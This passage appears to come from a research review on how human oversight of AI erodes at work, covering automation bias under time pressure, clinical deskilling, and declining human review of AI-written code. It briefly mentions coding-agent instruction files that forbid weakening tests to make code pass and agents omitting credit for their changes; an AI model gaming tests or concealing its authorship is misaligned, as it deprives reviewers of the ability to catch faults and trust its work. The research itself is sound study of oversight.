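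Some of the benefit that Hosseini and colleagues attribute to autonomy may come from the difference in screens. Leaders wore a smartphone on the arm that showed the current order and the next one, while followers read a tablet mounted on the back of the vehicle. A picker counting out nine pens at the shelf would find it easier to check the number on an arm than on a vehicle. The scoring also gave no credit for eight pens out of nine, so larger quantities were easier to get wrong, though this applied to leaders as well.

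The two Dutch experiments had opposite results on accuracy. Followers made fewer errors in the 2021 experiment and more in this one. Hosseini and colleagues found a gap of only 1.5 percentage points under the light workload, which chance could easily produce, but 11 points under the heavy one. Workload and screen placement, either of which an employer could change without replacing the robot, may therefore matter more than who walks in front.

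### Checking advice against the clock

A picker who takes the wrong item can compare it with the order, but someone who checks an AI system's advice often has nothing so definite to compare it with. Time pressure might make that person rely more on the advice, or search less before agreeing with it.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Some had five seconds for each bag and others had ten. For half of the bags, a program first showed whether it had detected a threat. The novices moved a small window over each image with a mouse and could see only what was inside it, so the researchers could measure how much of each bag they had searched.

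People with less time were worse at detecting threats, even with the program's help, and they searched less of the bags that contained none. The program was right 85% of the time, but people did worse with it than without it. In each block of 60 bags, it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so its all-clears were right 22 times out of 23. Those odds make it reasonable to cut the search short after an all-clear, but doing so lets the missed weapon through. The experiment counted late answers as "no threat", which may have exaggerated the harm from time pressure.

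When the advice arrives also matters. In two related luggage experiments, with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds, the shorter limit hurt performance if people saw the program's advice before they looked at the bag. If they looked at the bag first, it hurt only those working without the program. In both experiments, people working with the program mostly did worse than the program would have done alone.

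Relying on a system under time pressure can help workers. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* describes an experiment in which people searched for targets in a simulated drone mission. Those with less time depended more on an automated aid, which helped them when the aid was highly reliable and hurt them when it was not. Workers therefore need to know how reliable an aid is, which can be difficult.

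Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured this dependence more directly. They gave online participants logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien, using its symptoms and a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, a second-best one, which treated fewer symptoms, in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation straight away, and others only after giving their own answer. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with one that allowed 60 seconds for each alien and turned red when it ran out.

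| Condition | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score | Faulty advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timer | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| No AI, timer | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| Advice first, no timer | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| Advice first, timer | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Advice after own answer, no timer | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Advice after own answer, timer | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

The timer nearly halved the time per puzzle for people who had no AI or saw its advice first, and cut it by about 30% for those who saw the advice after answering. People without AI became much less accurate under the timer. Those with AI lost little accuracy, because they followed advice that was usually good. This is a real benefit, but an employer who looked only at speed and accuracy would miss that people who saw the advice first accepted 59% of the faulty recommendations with the timer, up from 41% without it.

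Faster workers also see more faulty advice, which makes the difference larger. At these average speeds, a person who sees the advice first completes about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without the timer and 29 with it. Since two in five recommendations are faulty, the timer raises the number of faulty ones accepted from two or three to about seven. A timed worker who answers before seeing the advice completes about 22 puzzles and accepts about four faulty recommendations. Showing the advice first therefore gives a timed worker about seven more puzzles and three more mistakes, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the patients. Half of the faulty recommendations were for a second-best medicine that still worked, which someone in a hurry may reasonably accept.

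Participants also differed a good deal in how much faulty advice they accepted, and those who accepted a lot in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. The half of participants who accepted less faulty advice did better than both the AI alone and people without AI, even under time pressure, while the other half did not beat both. Personality questionnaires only weakly predicted which group a person would fall into.

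An earlier experiment by the same team produced the most telling result on worker adaptation. In it, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without a timer. After working against the timer, people kept up the faster pace in the next shift without it. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that they had learned a quick way of doing the task and continued to use it. The next shift lasted only five minutes, so this is not evidence of a lasting change, but it does show that people may not return to their earlier behaviour when the pressure is removed. The same experiment did not find a clear rise in overreliance under the timer, perhaps because the hurried habits had carried over into the shifts without one.

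### Pathologists with ten seconds

Unlike the laypeople who solved puzzles about aliens, the participants in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) had relevant expertise. The 28 people tested worked in pathology; nearly all were qualified pathologists, and most had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

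With AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Everyone used the AI in the second round, so practice could account for part of the improvement. The countdown also increased the pathologists' reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it entirely.

Rosbach and colleagues then examined how often experts abandoned a correct judgement because of the AI. They used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI, experts moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with it. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. So although the AI improved the estimates on average, these changes of mind introduced more errors at the threshold than they corrected.

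The 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 assessments, and the rate was the same with and without the countdown. That figure understates the risk when the advice is wrong, because the AI was right in many of the assessments. The wrong answers missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Chance could explain that difference, because each group had only 19 cases and they varied widely.

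Participants with more experience relied on the AI less. Those who had been more confident when working alone also relied on it less, by a narrow margin, while those who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more. A manager may therefore learn very little from an overseer's reported confidence without knowing whether the overseer felt sure before seeing the AI's advice. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown. A pathologist with too many slides can at least spend 30 seconds on a hard one and make up the time elsewhere.

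Researchers have also begun to test pressures other than time. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people for whom a decision mattered more thought about it for longer, but they were no better at resisting wrong advice and showed a tendency, short of statistical significance, to accept it more often. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit they were unsure. This matters a great deal for oversight, because a reviewer who admits to being unsure can pass the case to somebody else. Paying people for accuracy made them more willing to admit uncertainty, with or without advice, but advice still reduced their willingness by nearly as much. The payment also improved their answers when advice was available.

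### Errors that outlast the system

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested whether people who make mistakes with a faulty AI system stop making them once it is removed. In three experiments, people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis, some of them with suggestions from an AI system that was wrong in a consistent way. Those people made the system's errors while they could see its suggestions, and they kept making them when they later did the task without it.

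The task was new to the participants, so they were in effect learning from the AI what the disease looked like. The effect might be weaker for specialists, who can compare a bad suggestion with years of other cases. But many workers now start using an AI system while they are still learning the task, which puts them in much the same position as Vicente and Matute's participants.

The finding also weakens a check for deference that relies on the decisions people make before they see the system's output. People who have used the system for months may already repeat its errors when they decide unaided, so a fairer comparison would include people who have never used it.

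### Unaided colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopies on real patients. The doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Many hospitals now use software that marks suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

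Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed without AI software once they were used to having it. They compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, covering 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later examinations, 39 more than they did. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the data are compatible with either a small decline or a very large one.

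The study is observational. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and the two periods fell at different times of year. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation, other trends and a changing mix of patients as possible explanations. The mix of patients is the most troubling, because after the software arrived the doctors used it for some examinations and not others. If they tended to use it for patients who were more likely to have growths, the unaided examinations would have found fewer even if the doctors' skills had not changed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several differences and the association remained, but they could adjust only for what the records contained.

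Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared at several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They took this as a sign of a real change in behaviour. A drop this widespread is less likely to have been produced by one or two careless people.

Even if the software caused the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. A doctor who has done 2,000 examinations is unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. But a doctor who has come to expect a marker on the screen might scan the bowel wall less actively, and keep doing so without the software. Such a habit could disappear after a week without the software, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Researchers could tell the two apart by following the same doctors for some months after removing the software.

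AI may have the opposite effect on people who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of doctors who had trained with and without detection software. Those who had trained with it performed better colonoscopies. The study used existing records and included only six doctors, so one gifted trainee could have tipped the result. Still, it is plausible that on-screen markers teach beginners where to look but lead experts to leave some of the searching to the software.

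### What support agents had learned

The strongest evidence that adaptation can build skill comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. Access to it raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

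These gains alone don't show that agents had learned anything, because they could have been pasting in the assistant's good replies. But the software sometimes failed without warning, and during these outages agents who had been using it kept part of their extra speed. The effect was larger among those who had used the assistant for longer and those who had followed its suggestions more closely.

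An unplanned outage is a good test because neither the agents nor their managers could choose its timing or prepare for it. The agents who had followed the AI most closely seem to have learned the most from it, which runs against a common worry about deference. They may also have been the keenest to learn, which would make the connection between following the AI and learning from it look stronger than it is.

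The outages measured how quickly agents dealt with a customer, but not whether they would notice a suggestion that was wrong but confidently worded. An agent could therefore have become better at the job without becoming better at overseeing the assistant. The two skills are connected, though, because a person who knows what a good reply looks like is better able to recognise a bad one. Bainbridge's complaint about automated plants was that later generations would never acquire that kind of knowledge.

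### Minutes, months and the cost of a mistake

| Task | Length of exposure | What participants had at stake | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order picking with a vehicle | One session | Course credits | Followers made more errors under a heavy workload |
| Luggage screening | 240 images | Course credit or nine euros | Less time meant worse detection, with or without AI |
| Alien puzzles | 20 minutes | $7, and $3 more for the best score | People in a hurry accepted more faulty advice |
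| Tumour estimates | 20 images with AI | No patient depended on the answer | Experts relied more on AI against the clock |
| Colonoscopy | Up to three months | Real patients' health | Unaided detection fell |
| Customer support | Months | Real customers | Part of the gain in speed survived outages |

The two studies with the longest exposure to AI gave opposite results, so time alone does not determine whether people gain or lose skill. Feedback may be part of the reason. A support agent learns within minutes whether a suggested reply solved the problem, but a doctor who misses an adenoma gets no sign of it, and the patient may not develop symptoms for years. Initial skill probably matters too. In both colonoscopy and customer support, the clearest benefits went to people with the most to learn, and the signs of decline appeared among experienced workers, who are also the people a hospital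 or call centre would ask to check the system. Two occupations are far too few to establish a pattern, though, and one study measured detection while the other measured speed.

The short experiments are better at isolating causes, but they leave out much of what makes a job tiring. The students in Hosseini and colleagues' experiment picked at most 231 products, while an Amazon picker averaged about ten times as many in a shift and had to work again the next day. Nobody knows how accurate the students would have been in the ninth hour. The leaders' results barely changed when their workload tripled, but fatigue might eventually have affected them too. Or the followers might have settled into a rhythm and improved.

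Fear of discipline is even harder to reproduce in an experiment. A university cannot threaten volunteers with dismissal, and a $3 bonus for the best score is a poor substitute for the threat of a disciplinary write-up. Fear could also make workers check the AI either more or less. Blame for missed errors encourages checking, while penalties for slowness or for disagreeing with the AI, like those naviHealth staff described, discourage it. Participants in the experiments on stakes had more reason to be right, but no manager was urging them to agree with the AI.

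Short studies can also underestimate how well people would oversee AI with more experience. The luggage screeners and puzzle solvers were beginners who had no time to learn where the AI tended to fail. Pathologists with longer careers relied on it less. Workers who dislike being led by a robot can leave, so those who remain after a year may cope better than a random group of students.

The systems in these experiments also failed unusually often. The luggage program was wrong about 15% of the bags and the alien doctor gave faulty advice 40% of the time, so participants were often reminded to stay alert. At work, a reviewer may see hundreds of sound recommendations before a bad one. Reviewers might become habituated to this, but a 20-minute session cannot reproduce that effect, so researchers have looked for it among people who review code for a living.

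## Software teams: what code review records show

Software teams' review logs let researchers look for habituation over months instead of minutes. A developer saves work in small bundles called commits, then opens a pull request when the work is ready to be added to the project's main code. Colleagues can comment on particular lines, request changes or approve. Somebody then merges the change, and the team later packages many merged changes into a release that users install. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, set out these stages to measure how much AI speeds up each one.

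A coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs programs by itself, can now do all the work up to and including opening the pull request. Review may then be the first time a person reads the code. Automated tests help, but they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, add that developers have traditionally come to understand each other's code through review. They cite earlier research in which reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and in which participation in review predicted the number of defects after release.

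Review records distinguish a substantive review, which includes a written comment from a person, from a silent approval, which does not.

### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He and colleagues analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Conditions were unusually favourable because the company paid for commercial coding tools without limiting their use, and about half of its repositories (the stores that hold each project's code) were less than two years old by the end of that period.

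The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That comparison cannot show how much of the rise came from AI, because everyone at the company faced the same target, holidays and new products in those months.

To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues relied on developers having started to use it at different times. Much as Burtch and colleagues did with warehouse injuries, they credited AI only with the part of a developer's rise in productivity that exceeded the change among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Early adopters were already far more productive than everyone else, but a lasting difference like this does not affect the result. The result would be distorted if developers also changed other habits in the month they adopted AI.

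On this basis, AI raised a developer's output 1.46-fold at the level of use reached by April 2026. About 12% came when the developer started using AI, and the rest came with accumulated use. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing. Practice could explain that pattern, but people with a lot to ship also have more reason to use the tools. Two stricter methods, which never use earlier adopters as a comparison, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, either of which could be due to chance. The nearest equivalent in the main analysis was 22%. However, 36 of the 113 developers in the "never used AI" group had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written, which would make the main estimate too low. AI could have raised the company's total by anywhere from about 1.5-fold to the full 2.09-fold, depending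 on how much of the rise that everyone shared was also due to AI.

Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests, although a target measured in pull requests gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The number of pull requests that fixed bugs or added features grew faster than the total. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how much the extra code was worth, and AI tools may write more lines to do the same job.

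### Who reviewed the extra changes

By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of changes to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half. The share of changes that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

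These percentages are shares of a much larger total, so the table converts them into numbers of changes. He and colleagues measured the growth in volume from January to April 2025 but give no dates for the 89% and the 39%, so the conversion assumes that all three baselines come from roughly the same period.

| Human review | Per 100 earlier changes | Same period's output later (310 changes) | Growth |
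|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Any human review | 89 | 211 | 2.4 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

A rough check suggests that the baselines match. With 1.5 times as many reviewers, the table implies that each person wrote about 1.1 times as many substantive reviews as before and gave almost twice as many silent approvals. The company's records for the median reviewer show a similar pattern, with commented reviews steady at about three a month while silent approvals roughly doubled. However, the substantive share had been as high as 48% of merged changes at one point before the order, and starting from that point would make the fall look steeper.

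The same table shows that people at this company were reviewing more code than ever, and that they had also stopped reviewing much of the code.

### Erosion or dilution

Oversight erodes when reviewers check each change less carefully than they used to, and is diluted when they check as carefully as before but can't get to every change. A tired or complacent reviewer may need a change of task, while an overloaded one needs fewer pull requests or more colleagues.

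Most of the evidence from this company points to dilution. Reviewers wrote as many comments as before and did not have time for more. They also did not approve AI-written code without scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall from 89% to 68% reflects that policy rather than a change in reviewers' attention.

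The doubling of silent approvals is harder to classify. A reviewer who approves twice as many changes without comment, on top of the usual commented reviews, has either spent more time reviewing overall or less time on each change. The extra approvals may have gone to simple changes that needed little review, or the reviewer may have stopped looking for reasons to object. The logs don't record reading time, so they can't show which explanation is right.

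Substantive reviews did not get faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received one took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because a smaller share of changes received substantive review.

Dilution can do as much damage as erosion. If nine times as many changes skip human review, each must be nine times less likely to contain a serious fault, or more faults will get through without any person having a chance to catch them. The changes could be that much safer if the company let only trivial ones skip human review, or if the AI reviewers were good. By the end, AI reviewers checked 84% of changes, so at most 16%, or about 50 of the 310 in the table, had no review of any kind. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends heavily on how many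 faults AI reviewers catch, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate them.

The measurable outcomes are mildly reassuring. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo faulty changes, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to open a new feature, which suggests that they were busier rather than cleaning up. These figures would probably have shown a sudden drop in quality, but they might not show a slow one. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and reverts don't capture code that works today but that nobody will understand in two years. And because the number of pull requests tripled while the share of reverts barely changed, the number of reverts nearly tripled.

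### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

The company's records are a poor test of habituation because they mix the effects of workload, policy and attention. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed individual reviewers instead. They used a public collection of pull requests that coding agents, mainly GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor, had submitted to open-source projects in 2025. They selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, which gave them 11,429 reviews in total.

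Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. Formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%, and inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

The 14.5-point rise compares the two extremes. When Yu and colleagues instead split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. This smaller rise is more reliable because people who reviewed a great deal may dominate the last tenth. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest did not change. Most reviews did not result in approval even in the last stage, so "rubber-stamping" does not describe the typical reviewer.

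Habituation would explain these results, but so would better code from the agents. All four agents received updates during 2025, and reviewers who have had good experiences with an agent are right to trust it more. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because comments fell as approvals rose, especially among the reviewers who had become more approving. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more code but inspect it just as closely.

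The number of comments depends at least partly on how many faults the code has, but this argument treats it as a measure of how closely reviewers inspect the code. If a reviewer read every line with the same care all year and the agent made a fifth fewer mistakes by the end, comments would fall by about a fifth and approvals would rise, which is close to what the records show. Approvals also tend to need fewer comments than requests for changes, so the two trends would be linked whatever caused them.

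Yu and colleagues have better evidence from comparing reviews of agents' pull requests with 11,415 reviews of human-written ones from the same projects. The two sets share 728 reviewers. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1%, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The rate for agents' changes was by then about ten percentage points higher than the rate for people's.

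But habituation to AI doesn't explain why the approval rate for human-written code fell. Projects may have begun giving their easier tasks to agents and leaving the harder ones to people. That would raise the approval rate for agents' code and lower the rate for human-written code, even if reviewers read as carefully as before. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, which is some evidence against this, though a ten-line change can be very hard to judge. The comparison also pools all reviewers each month, because too few individuals had enough reviews of both kinds to track each person's approval rates.

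Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of reviewers' experience from the effect of the date. If the agents were improving, approval should depend on the date, and if reviewers were changing, it should depend on how many reviews they had done. They found that approval depended on experience and hardly at all on the date. But each reviewer's experience grows as time passes, so the records contain little information for separating the two effects. People who reviewed code from several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, which is evidence that the change wasn't due to just one agent improving, but all three may have improved.

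The median wait between opening and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a growing backlog, perhaps with less active reading. The logs would look the same if reviewers were reading more slowly, but the fall in comments makes that less likely.

Reviewers become more willing to approve an agent's code as they see more of it. Nobody measured the quality of that code, so the records cannot show whether the reviewers had become complacent or had learned something true about the agents.

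### A gap that depends on how you count

Bodkin and colleagues asked whether AI-written changes get less human review in projects that build AI, where oversight arguably matters most. They examined 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations, and compared the period from October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests. Because they propose a new kind of audit for AI companies, a finding that human attention is declining would help their case, but they also report the analyses that weaken it.

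People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, roughly the same as in early 2024. The monthly rate for changes with a trace of AI was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted each repository by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests, the gap disappeared. In June 2026, for example, the rates were 71.2% with a trace of AI and 78.8% without when every pull request counted equally, but 78.1% and 78.2% with contributor weighting.

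To see how this can happen, suppose ten people on one project submit 100 AI-written changes, and their colleagues review 80. On another project, one person submits 100, and somebody reviews 40. Pooling the changes gives a review rate of 60%, while weighting the projects by their number of contributors gives 76%. The first figure describes the typical AI-written change, and the second describes the typical developer's project. Both are legitimate, but the first is probably more relevant to safety, because a fault does the same damage whether or not it comes from a typical project. Still, the gap between the figures doesn't show that developers in general review AI-written code less.

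Human review declined most clearly among 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 19.8% in June 2026. The accounts' share of all merged changes grew from 4.7% to 15.2%. Bodkin and colleagues assume that such accounts use automation, but they defined the group by volume alone and did not check whether AI wrote the code.

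Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate for AI-written changes was 36% of its early-2024 level, and the rate for other changes was 46%. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that this reflects reduced attention, but much of the decline comes from longer changes. Their monthly figures imply that, among changes with no trace of AI, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to 550 in January 2026. Comments per line dropped by over 40% in that time, but comments per change fell only 14%, from about 1.45 to 1.25. People were doing nearly as much reviewing per change, but each change contained more to review, as at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output.

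The "no AI" group almost certainly includes some AI-written code. Several tools leave no trace by default, and developers can remove the traces that other tools leave. That would make any difference between the two groups look smaller than it is, and it may be why their comment rates converged.

### More code than finished software

If human review and coordination limit what a team can deliver, a large increase in code should lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer and colleagues tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest host of shared code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately.

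Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits (a rise of 180%) and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues tested their method on Docker, a popular tool that does not use AI, and found a 23% rise in commits. Even if that whole rise were an error in the method, the effect of AI on commits would still be large. The effect on releases is smaller, so an error of that size would matter more. It also varies by tool, at 29% for Claude Code and close to zero for two other interactive agents.

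Demirer and colleagues attribute the falling gains to bottlenecks in the work that people still do. They fitted a simple model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. An elasticity of zero would mean that they combine only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. At 0.25, plentiful code mostly can't make up for scarce human effort, though it largely could if the elasticity were well above one. They based the estimate on autocomplete alone and describe the model as highly stylised. The estimate also doesn't establish that review is the bottleneck, because deciding what to build and preparing a release take human effort too.

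Releases are an imperfect measure of what users receive, since a team can put twice as many improvements into the same number of releases. But app store data show a similar pattern. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, while total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen in any of them. Either many of the extra applications are poor or people have not found them yet. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, a literature review by Farrag (2026), cites records from more than 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose by 98% and review time rose by 91%, but their organisations did not deliver software any better.

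The two studies of output point to different reasons why developers' gains grow over time. In the company data, gains grew with accumulated use, and people who used AI did not pull further ahead of those who didn't when a new model came out, which suggests that workers were adapting to the tools. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains of people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch slipped, levelled off for months, then rose sharply when a much better model arrived. This suggests that improvements in the tools mattered more than workers' adaptation. Neither result is decisive. By the last model release, only 36 developers at the company had any month without recorded AI use, so the comparison between users and non-users was weak. The early adopters of Claude Code may also have been unusually quick to learn, so that further practice added little.

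### Writing for the coding agent

Developers' adaptation is easier to see in the instructions they now write for coding agents. Many projects keep a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which an agent reads before it starts work. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active repositories in October 2026 and found such instructions in 26.3%, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median length of these instructions was 818 words.

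Much of this guidance is what a new colleague would need, such as how to build the project and which conventions to follow. Some of it addresses problems specific to the agents. About half of the projects have a rule about verifying work before declaring it done. Of the files with rules on writing tests, 8.1% forbid trivial tests and 4.9% forbid weakening a test to make the code pass. Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, automatically adds a warning that the framework may work differently from what the model learned in training, and 44 projects have that warning in their files.

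These files are a good example of bidirectional alignment. People do the extra work of writing them because the agent needs it, but they do it to make the agent behave as the team wants. Writing the files is much cheaper than retraining a model, so a small team can change a system that it could not otherwise alter. The work usually continues after the files are created, since developers or their agents had edited four in five of the instruction sets.

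The rules tend to accumulate. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 individual instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The average file more than tripled in length over its life, and the median file ended with 39 instructions. People seldom removed rules one at a time. Two-thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared when somebody rewrote most of the file at once, and the file then started growing again.

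Chakrabarti's explanation is that adding a rule is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing why somebody added it, and people soon forget. Consistent with this, people were less likely to delete an instruction the older it was. Old rules might also survive because they are good, but a model based on that idea fitted the data worse. Zarzycki found that 74% of the instructions in such files give no reason, so a developer who inherits one may be following a workaround for a fault that the agent no longer has. In Chakrabarti's simulations, AI maintainers that recorded their reasons kept the instructions close to the minimum length, while those that did not ended up with about three times as many as they needed.

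It is not clear how much the agents benefit. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 438 programming tasks with and without instruction files. The files raised the cost of the work by more than 20% on average but did not reliably raise the success rate. Developer-written files did better than AI-generated ones, but their 2.4% gain over having no file could easily be due to chance. The agents did follow the instructions, which led them to explore and test more. However, success meant passing a set of tests that probably did not check whether the code followed a team's house rules. The study also used models from late 2025, and newer ones may make better use of the files or need them less.

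People can adapt to what they believe about a system as readily as to how it behaves. Some of the effort that goes into configuration files for coding agents follows guides that recommend, for example, keeping the file below about 300 lines or placing instructions at the end. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that no controlled comparison had tested such recommendations by changing one feature at a time.

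Documentation is changing in the same direction. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes how publishers of technical manuals now add "Copy for AI" buttons and index files that help agents find things. Yet agents seldom open the traditional manuals stored with a project. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 working sessions and found that 60.5% of agents' interactions with documentation involved instruction files or the agents' own working notes, while only 1.3% involved API references, the manuals that explain how to call a piece of software. The logs did not capture agents' use of websites or of what a model had learned in training, so agents may rely on such manuals more than these figures suggest.

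Agents also write a lot of documentation. Gao and Chen found that 41.5% of a separate set of 33,097 pull requests from agents changed documentation. Reviewers therefore must check explanations as well as code. An explanation by the same agent is weak evidence that the code is right, since a misunderstanding could affect both. In the recorded sessions, Gao and Chen found no case of an agent explicitly checking its code against the documentation.

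Instruction files can determine whether reviewers know that AI wrote a change. Among projects with rules on commit messages, Zarzycki found that 7.5% forbid the agent to credit itself, and 59 projects require it to. Rules on pull requests, by contrast, require disclosure more often than they forbid it (5.8% versus 1.9%). A project may have harmless reasons for leaving out the credit, such as keeping its history tidy or making clear that a named person is responsible for the code. But reviewers who have learned which mistakes agents tend to make cannot use that knowledge unless they know which changes an agent wrote.

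## What workers say in interviews and surveys

Interviews and surveys are the simplest way to ask reviewers how carefully they read a change before approving it. Review logs cannot show this, but the reviewers usually know. Interviews and surveys can also cover jobs that leave no such logs. Their main weakness is that people can report how hurried or tired they feel much more reliably than how many mistakes they have missed.

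### Reviewers at a large software company

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at a large multinational software company how AI-written code had changed their reviewing. They interviewed 24 people, most of whom they chose for their heavy review load. They then emailed a survey in July and August 2026 to a random sample of 28,130 people who had recently commented on colleagues' code. They received 2,590 usable responses, a response rate of 9%, or 6% if only completed surveys count.

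Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so the best-known result comes from 322 people. Of these, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. The interviews suggest two reasons. Some reviewers said AI tools now catch the small faults, which gives them more time for design. Others said they had so much to review that they could look only at the most important parts. A reviewer whose job had improved and one who was barely coping could therefore both have agreed. Some design work may also have moved into review, since more respondents agreed than disagreed (44% to 20%) that authors discuss a design with them less before writing the code.

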